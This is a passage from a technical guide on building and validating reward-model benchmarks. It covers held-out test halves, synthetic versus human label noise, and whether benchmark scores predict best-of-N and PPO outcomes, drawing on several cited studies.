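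Repeatedly tuning against the test inflates scores even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a developer tries 100 changes to a training method, and each alters 10% of the model's choices on the 240 pairs without making the model better or worse overall. If the changes' effects are unrelated, the best-scoring change will appear to raise accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

The builder can write 480 pairs to the same plan, publish half of them and keep the rest hidden. Developers submit their training code, and the builder runs it and scores the result on both halves. One half may be harder by chance, so the builder compares each method with the plain loss, which nobody has tuned to the public half. If the plain loss scores 80% on both halves and a new method scores 86% on the public half and 80% on the hidden one, tuning to the public half probably explains the six-point gap. With 240 pairs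 in each half, a gap of that size can also arise by chance, so the builder should look for the same pattern in several methods.

Every score on the hidden half gives developers some information about it, so the builder should limit submissions and eventually publish that half and write a new one. Even with new pairs, a developer who learns the 8, 4, 2 and 1 point weights can produce unlimited clean training data. The rules must therefore restrict every method to the supplied training and tuning pairs.

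### Artificial noise and human noise

A program generates the labels in the four injected conditions, and real labellers may make different kinds of errors. To check this, the builder can have ten people label 200 of the training pairs, 50 at each level of closeness, and label them again a few days later. The labellers should see the data sheets, except in a comparison with the hidden-facts condition, where they should see only the prices.

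All four conditions change the same share of labels, but they produce different patterns when the labeling is repeated. The table assumes that slips are drawn at random again for each repeat, while tastes and missing facts stay the same.

| Measure | Uniform flips | Close pairs | Two groups | Hidden facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that differ from the key | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Rates at leads of 1, 3, 7 and 15 points | 20, 20, 20, 20% | 40, 40, 0, 0% | 20, 20, 20, 20% | 27, 27, 27, 0% |
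| Same person gives a different answer | 32% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Two people disagree | 32% | 24% | 24% | 0% |
| At least six of ten people differ from the key | 0.6% of pairs | 8% of pairs | 8% of pairs | 20% of pairs |

The last row is important because an average error rate doesn't show whether people make the same mistakes. If each person independently mislabels 20% of the pairs, the majority label should be wrong on only about one of the 200 pairs. If it is wrong on 40, the people probably all lack the same fact.

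Human labels are unlikely to match any one column. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, people contradicted their earlier choices more often when their preference was slight, but sometimes did so when it was strong. That pattern lies somewhere between uniform flips and flips only among close pairs.

When the patterns differ, the builder should add a condition fitted to the human labels and keep the original four conditions for diagnosis. Suppose people are wrong on 40%, 25%, 11% and 4% of the labels at the four leads, or 20% overall. The builder then reverses 400, 250, 110 and 40 labels at those leads, again 800 in total. If mistakes also depend on length, the builder should use different rates for pairs where the better response is longer and pairs where it is shorter.

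If the training methods rank in the same order as under uniform flips, the unrealistic noise didn't affect their ranking. If the order changes, any claim about real labels should be based on the fitted condition. Even a good fit applies only to the labelers and the type of question in the sample. Specialists who label medical answers may make quite different mistakes from volunteers who compare phone plans.

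### Does the ranking predict use?

A benchmark can pass all these checks and still produce a ranking of reward models that doesn't matter to developers. Malik and colleagues checked RewardBench 2 for this problem using 113 reward models. The language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven existing tests, and each reward model picked one response per prompt. Across the reward models, the average quality of the picks had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores.

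If the 113 models are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.82 to 0.91, but many of them came from the same few families. The correlation was lower for the section on ties and for Focus, which tests whether a response stays on topic. The researchers point out that none of the seven tests required those skills, so a weak correlation doesn't mean the skills are useless.

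A high correlation is also easier to get when some models are very poor. In the team's detailed results, eight models share the language model's lineage, were trained on unflipped labels, and scored between 55 and 69 on RewardBench 2. Among these eight, the correlation between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results is only about 0.35. That figure is very uncertain, but it suggests that the benchmark is much more useful for identifying bad models than for ranking decent ones.

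The link was even weaker for reinforcement learning. The team used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the language model, matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
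| The same, but trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Same lineage, different training prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

Flipped labels did real harm, and the benchmark detected it. But among the nine models in the first row, a 19-point range in RewardBench 2 scores made no visible difference after PPO. The three models with the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results barely improved the language model, apparently because their base model was different from the language model's. This matters less in the running example, where every reward model has the same base, but a developer using the results should choose a reward model and a language model from the same family.

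Ma and colleagues report a Spearman rank correlation of 0.26 between Personalized RewardBench and best-of-16 results, and 0.37 with PPO results. They call these correlations strong because two earlier personalized benchmarks had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. But all these correlations come from only six reward models, and with so few, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The confidence intervals they cite as support are for each model's accuracy, not the correlations.

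Most of the mismatch comes from one model, internlm2-1_8b-reward, which had the lowest accuracy of the six on the benchmark, about 54%, but came second in both uses. Without it, the best-of-16 correlation would be 0.70. The PPO results are also erratic. Training included no penalty for drifting from the original language model, and training with one reward model lowered the score on arts questions from 0.12 to 0.01.

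In the main results, the reward models didn't receive the user's profile, so they could pick the right response only when the user's wishes overlapped with what most people like. Annotators also rated the rejected responses 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on a five-point scale for general quality. The benchmark may therefore have measured general quality more than personalization, while the test of use scored responses on the user's personal criteria. This mismatch is a more basic reason to expect a weak link between the two.

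Results from Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues suggest that rewording a benchmark's questions can make it better at predicting how reward models perform in use. They trained one reward model normally and another to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. The second model did worse on RewardBench's ordinary chat questions (90.5% against 93.6%) but better on the reworded ones (82.6% against 78.3%). In best-of-64 selection, its picks won more often, with win rates of up to 59%. The reworded questions, unlike the ordinary ones, therefore ranked the two models in the same order as best-of-64 selection did. But this is a single comparison, and the same language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, both wrote the paraphrases and judged the responses.

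### A cheap best-of-N check

Each of Malik and colleagues' PPO runs took two days on 16 GPUs, so a small project will usually have to use best-of-N selection instead. The builder can run a first test on the 320 responses described earlier for the running example, but these come from the same recipe as the test core. To check whether the recipe resembles real use, the builder needs responses that a language model wrote without a list of attributes.

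1. A language model writes 16 responses to each of 60 new product questions, with the data sheet in its prompt.
2. Every trained reward model picks one response per question. Six methods and five sets of labels give 30 reward models.
3. Readers who don't know which model picked a response score it on the 15-point scale. They also score one random pick per question. Reward models often pick the same response, so there is much less to read than the 1,800 choices suggest.
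4. The builder averages the points for each reward model and compares the order with the order on the test core.

The language model that generates the responses shouldn't be too good. Malik and colleagues tried stronger ones, but too many of the 16 responses were correct, so the reward model's choice hardly mattered. If random picks average 13 of the 15 points, the builder should switch to a weaker model.

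If scores vary between questions with a standard deviation of 4 points, each average has a standard error of about 0.5 points. That is precise enough to detect a model that ignores the facts, but not to rank methods that differ by a few tenths of a point. The builder should calculate the correlation with and without the worst models, such as those that ignore the facts, because a few of them can make any test look predictive.
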